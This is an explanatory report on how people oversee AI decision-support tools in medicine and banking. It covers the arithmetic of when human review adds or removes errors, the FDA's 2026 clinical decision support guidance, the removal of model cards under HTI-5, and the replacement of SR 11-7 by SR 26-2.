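# Human oversight of AI decision support in healthcare and financial risk management

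## What does it mean for a person to oversee a decision-support tool?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to a person who makes or approves a decision. Hospitals use these tools to read scans and to flag patients whose condition may be worsening. Banks use them to rate borrowers and to identify payments that look like fraud or money laundering, and health insurers use them to sort requests for cover. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct, limit or stop such a tool. Regulators in medicine and finance both ask for human oversight but mean rather different things by it.

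For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram on which software has outlined a small area as a suspected tumour. She examines the area herself, compares it with the patient's earlier images and decides whether to call the patient back. Similarly, a loan officer may review an application from a bakery. The bank's model puts the chance of default within a year at 6%, which is above the bank's limit of 5%, so the tool recommends refusal. The officer knows about a new supply contract that the model has no data on. He can accept the recommendation or decide against it, which is called overriding the tool.

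Both are reviewers doing case review, in which a person checks one recommendation before it takes effect. The arrangement is somewhat odd because developers build many of these tools to do better than human experts, and then, as Sterz and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the same experts oversee them.

### Who checks the case, who checks the tool, who can stop it

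In case review, a person checks one recommendation at a time. A radiologist who rejects a wrong flag protects one patient, but she cannot tell from that scan whether the software has begun to fail on images from the hospital's new scanner. In model oversight, people look for such failures by checking how a tool performs over many cases, and they decide whether and how staff may use it. Somebody also needs the power to stop the tool for some or all patients or customers, and that person need not be the reviewer or analyst who spotted the problem.

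*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology department. The radiologist corrects a patient's AI-generated report. Clinical safety officers watch for drift, the change in a model's accuracy over time, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. If the tool has a fault, the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. These are roles rather than individuals, so a radiologist who corrects a report and also passes on a pattern of errors contributes to two of them.

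In a bank, the loan officer reviews individual applications. For company borrowers, *Article 173 Integrity of assignment process* (2013), part of the European capital rules, also requires an independent party who does not directly benefit from the lending decision to complete or approve the borrower's rating. Validation staff oversee the model itself by testing whether it is sound and performs as intended, and internal auditors judge whether that testing is rigorous. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It mentions limits on a model's use as one possible control but does not specify which officer can stop a model, so each bank has to decide.

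Much of the literature uses different terms for oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "in the loop" as approving each decision, one "on the loop" as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Approving every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Aggregate review can handle high volumes but finds harm to individuals late. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the form of oversight to the risk. They recommend a human in the loop for clinical decision support and on the loop for financial fraud detection, where periodic intervention can limit the danger without slowing operations. These labels are useful for describing a person's role in the process, but they don't show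 whether that person can oversee it effectively.

### Where medicine and finance start

In medicine, the idea of oversight starts with a licensed professional. The *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022) of the World Medical Association (WMA), the international body that sets ethical standards for physicians, makes the health of individual patients a physician's primary duty. It also forbids physicians to change a sound medical judgement because of instructions contrary to medical considerations. The WMA's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) extends this to software through the term "physician-in-the-loop", which means that a licensed physician, not just any user, reviews all AI outputs before they shape care and keeps final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy. The statement is professional ethics rather than law, and it is not entirely consistent,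 since its preamble accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability.

In finance, the starting point is that an institution can lose money. The US agencies define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences" associated with models. European rules treat human judgement as a complement to statistical models. Article 174 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as the UK text stood in January 2024, covers banks that use models to sort borrowers into risk grades. These banks must add "human judgement and human oversight" to the model, and the judgements must take into account relevant information that the model does not consider. The bakery's new contract is an example. The banks must also document how they combine judgement with model results.

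In finance, discrimination law requires equal treatment of customers. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other listed traits. Guidance on model risk is a poor substitute for such a law, because a model that treated two groups unequally at no cost to the bank would not obviously count as a model risk.

These starting points lead to different attitudes to overrides. Doctors override a tool as part of their duty to the patient, while banks also treat an override as something to test. According to the guidance reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should regularly compare a model's performance before and after overrides, and act if the overrides have significantly weakened its predictive power. The WMA wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final clinical decisions, but it does not ask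 them to check whether doctors' overrides were improvements.

### How many alerts are correct

Whether an override is likely to be an improvement depends partly on statistics unrelated to the reviewer. A tool's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. When an alert appears, the reviewer most wants to know how likely it is to be correct. She can't work that out from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on how common real cases are.

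Suppose a tool screens 100,000 cases, of which 1% are real, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless cases | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of 5,850 alerts, 900 are correct, or about 15%. The other 4,950 are false alarms on cases that need no action. If 10% of cases were real, two-thirds of the tool's alerts would be correct; if only one case in a thousand were real, fewer than 2% would be. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise the tool as correct on about 95% of cases, even though the staff who review its alerts find that about 85% of them are false.

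### When review lowers the number of errors

Let the tool be wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, and also overturns a share w of its correct advice. Review then removes e·c errors per case and adds (1 − e)·w new ones. It lowers the number of errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·w.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 4% of its good advice. If the tool errs in 10% of cases, review removes 6 errors per hundred cases and adds 3.6, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.6%. If the tool improves and errs in only 5% of cases, the same reviewer removes 3 errors and adds 3.8, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%. If c is the share of errors corrected and w is the share of good advice overturned, review increases errors whenever the tool's error rate is below w/(c + w), which is 6.25% here.

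This reviewer is fifteen times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, so a reviewer can be good at spotting errors and still do net harm. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score misestimated risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. The finding is encouraging, but it shows only that c was larger than w, not that the overrides did more good than harm. Green was more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), concluding from a range of experiments that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from an algorithm.

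*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. As a rough estimate, these figures imply that across all cases people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors (c) and replaced about 18% of its correct answers with wrong ones (w). They removed roughly 10 errors per hundred cases and added roughly 14, so on average the AI alone would have done better than the AI with a human making the final decision.

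Four of the ten datasets came from medicine and none from lending, and some of the other participants were lay people judging hotel reviews or deepfake videos. The averages are therefore a weak guide to a trained radiologist. They do correct a common picture of what goes wrong, though. Most worry about oversight concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag, which lowers c. In these data people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in about 3% of cases, and rejected its correct answer in about 14%. (In at least two of the studies people recorded their own view before they saw the AI's, which probably holds automation bias down.)

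Berger and colleagues favour a different procedure. The person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they differ, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This outperformed giving the person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain came from overturning the AI's correct answers much less often, although the procedure also caught fewer of its errors. It needs a second reviewer in between a fifth and a half of cases.

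### When some errors are worse than others

The condition so far counts every error as equally costly. Few people in either sector would accept that. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the contrast is between a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, and a hospital that misses a breast cancer. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.)

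Let H be the average harm of the errors that a reviewer removes, and K the average harm of those that the reviewer adds. Review lowers total harm if

e·c·H > (1 − e)·w·K.

At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer from the earlier example now does more good than harm as long as the errors they remove are, on average, at least 27% more harmful than the errors they add.

The effect of review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. For simplicity, this example applies a c of 60% and a w of 4% to every case in the table. A reviewer who looks only at the 5,850 alerts dismisses 2,970 false alarms and wrongly dismisses 36 real cases. This does more good than harm unless a missed case is more than 82.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A reviewer who looks only at the 94,150 cases without an alert finds 60 of the 100 real cases that the tool missed, but raises 3,762 new false alarms. This is worthwhile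 only if a missed case is at least 63 times as harmful as a false alarm, even before counting the reviewer's time. A hospital might accept such a ratio for cancer, but a bank checking card payments probably would not.

### What a reviewer needs

An organisation cannot tell from its override rate which side of the line it is on. Suppose two reviewers use a tool that errs in 5% of cases, and each overrides 6.8% of its recommendations. One corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 4% of the good advice; the other corrects 90% and overturns 2.4%. The first introduces more errors than they correct, while the second corrects about twice as many as they introduce. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, makes the same point about a process with almost no overrides, which may have an excellent tool or reviewers who rely on it too heavily. An external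 audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, and the EDPS rightly treats the figure as a reason to ask questions rather than as a verdict. Organisations need to measure reviewers' performance separately on correct and incorrect advice, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends on the basis of three experiments.

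The EDPS takes four necessary conditions for a good reviewer from Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", or a real commitment to reducing the risk. It treats time, training and expertise separately, mostly as things the employer has to provide. In practice, a reviewer needs time, competence, information and authority, plus a motive to use them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), has a similar list that includes diligence and independence.

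The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these conditions into things an auditor could look for. It is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and binds no hospital or commercial bank, but little in it is peculiar to public bodies:

- For time, each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- For competence, training includes known failures of the tool, and managers periodically test reviewers' decisions without it.
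- For information, the screen gives a confidence score and a plain-language reason for each output.
- For authority, the job description states the power to override, and operators can halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal.

Formal authority to override a tool can be hard to use in practice. Employment advisers in Poland had the power to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers between 2014 and 2019, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. People overseeing a tool may also lack the motive to correct unfair recommendations. In experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending, which the EDPS also reports, participants did not tend to prefer a fair system's recommendations to an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

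The checklist also includes a way to measure c directly. Supervisors slip simulated errors into the work and record how many the reviewers catch, as airport security staff do with fictional weapons in X-ray images. Supervisors could measure w by checking what reviewers did with a sample of correct recommendations.

The EDPS checklist warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed. Yet a given reviewer removes more errors when the tool errs more often. Review is therefore worthwhile only for tools that are good enough to deploy but wrong often enough that the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. For the reviewer in the example, the tool's error rate must exceed 6.25%, if all errors count equally. The EDPS does not specify a maximum error rate.

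## What must a clinician be able to check before following a tool's advice?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a device. Makers of many devices need the FDA's permission before selling them. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support tools from these rules through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A tool must meet four criteria to qualify. The most important for human oversight is that a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for the tool's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

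Congress in effect accepted the clinician's check as a substitute for the government's. If a clinician can see the basis for a tool's recommendation, and the tool meets the other criteria, its maker can sell it without prior FDA review. Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect a bank to validate its credit-scoring model no matter how clearly it explains the scores to its loan officers.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance doesn't bind developers, but it identifies which products the FDA intends to treat as devices.

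### The four criteria

The first criterion concerns the tool's data. A tool fails this criterion if it analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph. A pattern means repeated measurements, so a tool may use one blood glucose result from the laboratory but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It may also use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself.

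Under this criterion, software that analyses an image is a device even if a clinician can easily check its advice. For example, a radiologist can compare the software's outline of a suspected tumour with the mammogram in front of her, but the software is still a device.

Under the second criterion, an exempt tool may use medical information about the patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines and published studies. In 2022 the FDA limited the patient information to what professionals commonly discuss in a clinical conversation. As the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency now also accepts other relevant information if well-understood and accepted sources support it.

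Under the third criterion, the tool must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Software that advises patients or their carers is therefore a device. The FDA also interprets the criterion as excluding software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A tool that ranks several treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, while one that gives a diagnosis generally does not.

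The fourth criterion is independent review.

### What independent review requires

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- **Intended use:** the tool's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
- **Inputs:** the data that the tool needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they have to be.
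- **Algorithm and validation:** a plain account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the tool is likely to work for her own patients.
- **The individual patient:** what the tool knows and does not know about this person, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The FDA expects this of complex and proprietary software too. Developers may take a different approach if it also lets the clinician review the basis of the advice. Some may need to test their screens on users. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the list of recommended information carries over from 2022, but the agency now puts much more weight on whether clinicians can use it. Developers should start with the details that matter most to the decision and avoid overloading the reader.

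Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One tool ranks treatments for cancer and the other ranks treatments for depression, both using outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out those that most closely match the patient. The depression tool fails because the clinician cannot read the full reports or see which studies resemble her patient, even though the tool states its purpose and inputs clearly and the decision isn't urgent.

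A large training set is not enough either. Another FDA example is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the patient's record or which variables influenced the recommendation. The developer also doesn't give details such as the mix of breast density and ethnicity in the data, so the clinician can't tell whether the results apply to her patient.

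A clinician can fairly easily check advice based on a published guideline if the tool shows the guideline beside the patient's data. A machine-learning model that weighs hundreds of entries from a health record has no such text to show, so its developer must find another way to explain which entries mattered.

The criterion covers two of the things a clinician needs to review a tool's advice, information and time. It does not set a minimum accuracy for the tool or require the clinician to read what the developer discloses. Nor does it require anyone to measure how many of the tool's errors clinicians correct, or how much good advice they reject. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

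### A heart-risk tool on both sides of the border

The most substantial change in 2026 concerns tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA still regards a specific output as failing the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool otherwise meets the criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The FDA considers such a tool legally a device, so it could reverse this policy without new legislation.

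One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. The tool uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for this tool unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

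Suppose one version of a tool predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years, and another predicts it over the next 24 hours. Both can use the same inputs, which are all ordinary medical information, so the first two criteria do not separate them. Both also give the doctor a single prediction, but they differ in how long the doctor has to examine it. If the ten-year risk is 18%, the doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure again, compare the figure with a guideline, read about the tool's validation and discuss medication at the next appointment. If the 24-hour risk is 18%, the doctor has to decide almost at once whether to admit the patient.

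The FDA's position is that no tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Better documentation would therefore not make the 24-hour version meet it.

The guidance contains several more pairs of this kind:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
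| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
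| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

In the top two rows, the main difference is how soon somebody has to act. In the bottom two it is the data.

### Deregulation or a modest revision?

Legal commentators disagreed about how far the FDA had gone. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described a more hands-off approach that would let developers sell more products without the agency's prior review. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on the legal website JD Supra, argued that the FDA had expanded the ways clinicians could use software without it counting as a device by removing its 2022 discussion, under the third criterion, of the software's level of automation and the urgency of the decision. Cooley called the changes incremental and considered much of the text a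 reframing of earlier positions. It also noted that the FDA had moved its reference to automation bias to the fourth criterion.

On urgent tools, Cooley has the better argument. A tool must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so one that fails the fourth is a device even if it meets the third. The FDA still considers automation and time pressure, but now under the fourth criterion instead of the third. The National Law Review found leftover wording, perhaps an oversight, under which time-critical tools still failed the third criterion. The FDA deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages when it reissued the guidance on 29 January, but several examples still describe an urgent tool as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

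The FDA has loosened its policy on tools that give a single recommendation. When only one option is appropriate, a developer no longer has to add alternatives to avoid device rules. The effect of this change depends on what counts as the only appropriate option, and the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge that. The FDA's own examples apply this standard loosely. One tool recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose between several, and the heart-risk tool does not recommend an option at all.

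### Urgent tools and the limits of checking

The criteria also affect how developers design their products. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation can predict risk over years instead of hours, use laboratory results instead of continuous signals, and show the reasoning behind each recommendation. Showing the reasoning helps the reviewer, but giving up data may only leave the tool less well informed. For example, the FDA exempts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids, provided it meets the fourth criterion, but regulates software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. The hourly readings are probably the better guide when a patient's condition is changing quickly.

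Doctors need to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, quickly. This urgency makes an early warning valuable, but it also prevents the clinician from checking the warning. The FDA notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. False alarms, which can outnumber correct alerts when a condition is rare, make checking harder because clinicians have to pick out the real cases in a hurry.

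The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. The agency examines the tool before sale, a form of model oversight that makes up for weak case review but doesn't give the clinician any more time. Some devices act without a clinician's review and depend on this examination even more. European device law has no equivalent to the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check.

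There is disagreement about how much protection the FDA's examination gives. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by a critic of recent deregulation, reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. The lack of a trial is not always a problem, because researchers can use stored scans to test whether software finds tumours. A more serious problem for hospitals is that most public summaries of the evidence lack details of study design, sample size and patients' demographics, according to a 2025 analysis cited in the essay. The essay also argues that the FDA's system was never designed to track how an AI product's performance changes after sale.

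### What health-record software must disclose

Hospitals run many predictive tools inside their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for this software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

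In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which added the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes", including the tool's developer and funder, intended use, training data, validation and performance. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association. This description is often called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage risks, such as those to safety, fairness and privacy. The requirements applied whether or not the FDA regulated the tool as a device.

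ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, removes both the disclosures and the risk-management duty. It appeared on 28 October 2026, and the old duties apply until the removal takes effect on 28 December. ONC went ahead with removing model cards but dropped many of its other proposed cuts. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removed 14.

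Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in healthcare, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but that figure is little help in estimating the cost of model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms while it was still evaluating the details.

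A large majority of the public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers of model cards were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams rather than clinicians. The Regulatory Review had made the same case before ONC finalised the rule, arguing that hospitals used the disclosures to compare vendors and audit tools already in use, and that without a standard format each hospital would have to make its own enquiries. ONC's evidence that clinicians seldom read model cards shows that the cards did little for case review, but they could still be useful for model oversight.

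ONC's evidence also raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for tools when clinicians can review the basis of the advice. Much of the information the FDA recommends providing for that review also appeared on the model cards. If clinicians rarely look at it, the exemption depends on a check that they often don't make. However, the FDA also recommends patient-specific information, such as a warning that a test result is missing, which a clinician is more likely to notice than a description of the training data behind a link.

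Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum requirement for tools outside the FDA's device review. This is slightly overstated, since a tool that doesn't let clinicians review its advice loses its exemption and counts as a device. But the FDA does not inspect exempt tools before sale, so in practice the developer decides whether its own explanations are good enough. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who could interpret the answers.

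### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the health department applied this ban by regulation to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple formulas and flowcharts as well as AI. Hospitals and other organisations under the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find. They had to comply by May 2025, and ONC still cited the rule in October 2026 as a reason for dropping model cards.

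ONC is removing a standard source of information that Section 1557 requires hospitals to look for. The duty under Section 1557 falls on the hospital, which needs to know a tool's inputs to comply. According to HIMSS, the source attributes included whether a tool used specific demographic data.

Section 1557 is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. A sepsis tool that missed half the cases in every patient group would be dangerous, but it would not obviously discriminate against anyone.

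### States that require the review itself

These federal rules affect what clinicians can find out about a tool, but they don't require clinicians to review its advice. Some states have gone further. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients about their use of AI. These requirements are close to the World Medical Association's idea of a physician-in-the-loop, but they are legally binding.

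A 2025 Illinois law that covers only psychotherapy forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans that a licensed professional has not reviewed and approved. Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

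States still differ widely in their rules on AI in healthcare. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes states setting their own rules on AI in mental health care, chatbot disclosures, and ambient scribes, which draft clinical notes from a recorded consultation. A hospital group that works in several states may therefore need different review procedures for the same tool.

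A legal duty to review is also hard to enforce. The Texas law ties the review to standards for medical records, which concern accuracy and completeness. It does not specify how long a review should take or how many records one doctor can reasonably check in a day. In California, a clinic can omit the notice once a doctor has approved the message, whether the doctor skimmed it or checked every statement against the patient's chart.

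## How must a bank check the models behind its risk decisions?

In a bank, people who never meet the customer do much of the checking before a loan officer sees any recommendation, whereas the medical rules mostly concern what a clinician can check after receiving one. From 2011 to 2026, the main US text on this work was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

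Both texts are guidance rather than law. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, but it describes the work in more detail, so it is the better guide to what happens to a model at each stage of its life.

### From purpose to approval

Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts whether a small firm will default on a loan within a year. The developers first write down what the model is for. This limits how the bank can later use it, since a model built for shops and restaurants may not work for farms. The developers choose data that represent the bank's own borrowers, compare their method with alternatives, and test the model on extreme inputs and unusual market conditions. They document their choices in enough detail for an outsider to understand how the model works and where it is weak.

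Validators then examine the model. Under SR 11-7, they should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes. Developers can run some of the tests if an independent person reviews the work critically. The validators question the design and the choice of data, and check whether small changes in the inputs cause implausibly large changes in the result. They also compare the model's predictions with what happened to borrowers whose data the developers did not use. If the model gave 1,000 such borrowers an average default risk of 4%, about 40 should have defaulted. If 70 did, the developers need to explain the difference.

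In the 2011 version, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of models the bank launches has the wrong incentives, however skilled she is. A junior analyst may find a serious flaw but lack the influence to get anyone to fix it. The agencies suggested judging influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation.

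The business unit that uses the model is its "owner" and answers for its performance. The owner must make sure the model has passed validation and approval. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict the model. They can also let it run temporarily before validation is complete, subject to deadlines and limits on its use. If validators find significant flaws, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. It should reject a model that it can't fix.

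These steps also apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep the code secret, but under SR 11-7 the bank should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model. The bank should then check the model against its own borrowers' results. Hospitals will soon have to negotiate for similar evidence themselves.

### Use, monitoring and retirement

Once the model is in use, loan officers and their managers are often the first to notice odd results. The Federal Reserve and OCC welcomed their complaints but did not want banks to rely on them, because users seldom object to a result that benefits them. An officer paid according to how much he lends will complain about wrong refusals but has little reason to question a wrong approval. Banks therefore also need criticism from people outside the business line.

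SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year. Staff check that the data are still accurate, compare the model's estimates with those from other sources such as credit bureaus, and test its predictions against outcomes. Banks must wait at least a year for complete outcomes when a model predicts default within one year, so they also need early-warning measures, such as the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. Monitoring is particularly important in good economic times, when few borrowers default and a weak model can look sound.

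The annual review also covered overrides. The agencies saw an override as a sign that the model was in some way not working as intended, and wanted banks to record the reasons and track the results. If officers override often, or if their overrides consistently improve on the model, the model probably needs rebuilding. If officers keep approving firms like the bakery because of new supply contracts, and those firms repay, the bank should try to add supply contracts to the model's data, which would make many of these overrides unnecessary.

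When a model's errors stay outside the range the bank has set, developers adjust or rebuild it, and the bank tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes before retiring the old one. Under SR 11-7, a bank's model inventory included recently retired models. SR 26-2 mentions only models in development or in use, but an auditor investigating bad loans may well need to know about the retired model used to approve them.

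### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks under the agencies' supervision, with less work for small ones | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | If a lack of data or other limits prevent validation, with extra controls | Also for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
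| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Outside the guidance |

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies dropped the advice to link validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also dropped the passage on overrides, which had advised banks to compare reviewers' decisions with results. That second change matters more for human oversight. Banks can still make this comparison, and SR 26-2 recommends comparing models' outputs with real outcomes, but a bank could follow the new text in full without finding out whether its officers' overrides were sound.

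SR 11-7 already recommended effort in proportion to a model's materiality, and the new guidance gives materiality more weight. Materiality combines a model's exposure (how much the bank's business depends on it) with its purpose. A model that sets limits for a large loan portfolio is material and needs thorough validation. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

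Materiality measures how much a model matters to the bank. A large bank could therefore treat a model that decides on a small portfolio of emergency loans as immaterial, even if those decisions determine whether thousands of poor customers can repair a car or pay the rent.

The $30 billion threshold leaves out the great majority of US banks. The agencies expect smaller banks to manage models through their ordinary controls, unless they use many complex models or do unusual business. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may fill some of the gap. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

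SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This concession is limited, because the agencies had already adopted a general rule in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. They also warn in a footnote to the new text that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model therefore has to show that the bank's conduct is unsafe, unsound or illegal, not just that it departs from the guidance, and this is harder before the model has lost any money. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI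 Cyber Risks*.

### The tools left out

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as one a bank uses to score a small firm. If a language model reads the same firm's accounts and drafts a memo recommending refusal, the guidance does not apply to the memo and the bank has to choose its own controls, even though the memo may influence the loan officer more than the score does.

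In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request would only gather opinions before the agencies decided whether to act. In June The Daily Record (2026) still described it as planned, and by early December there was no sign that the agencies had published it. (The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.)

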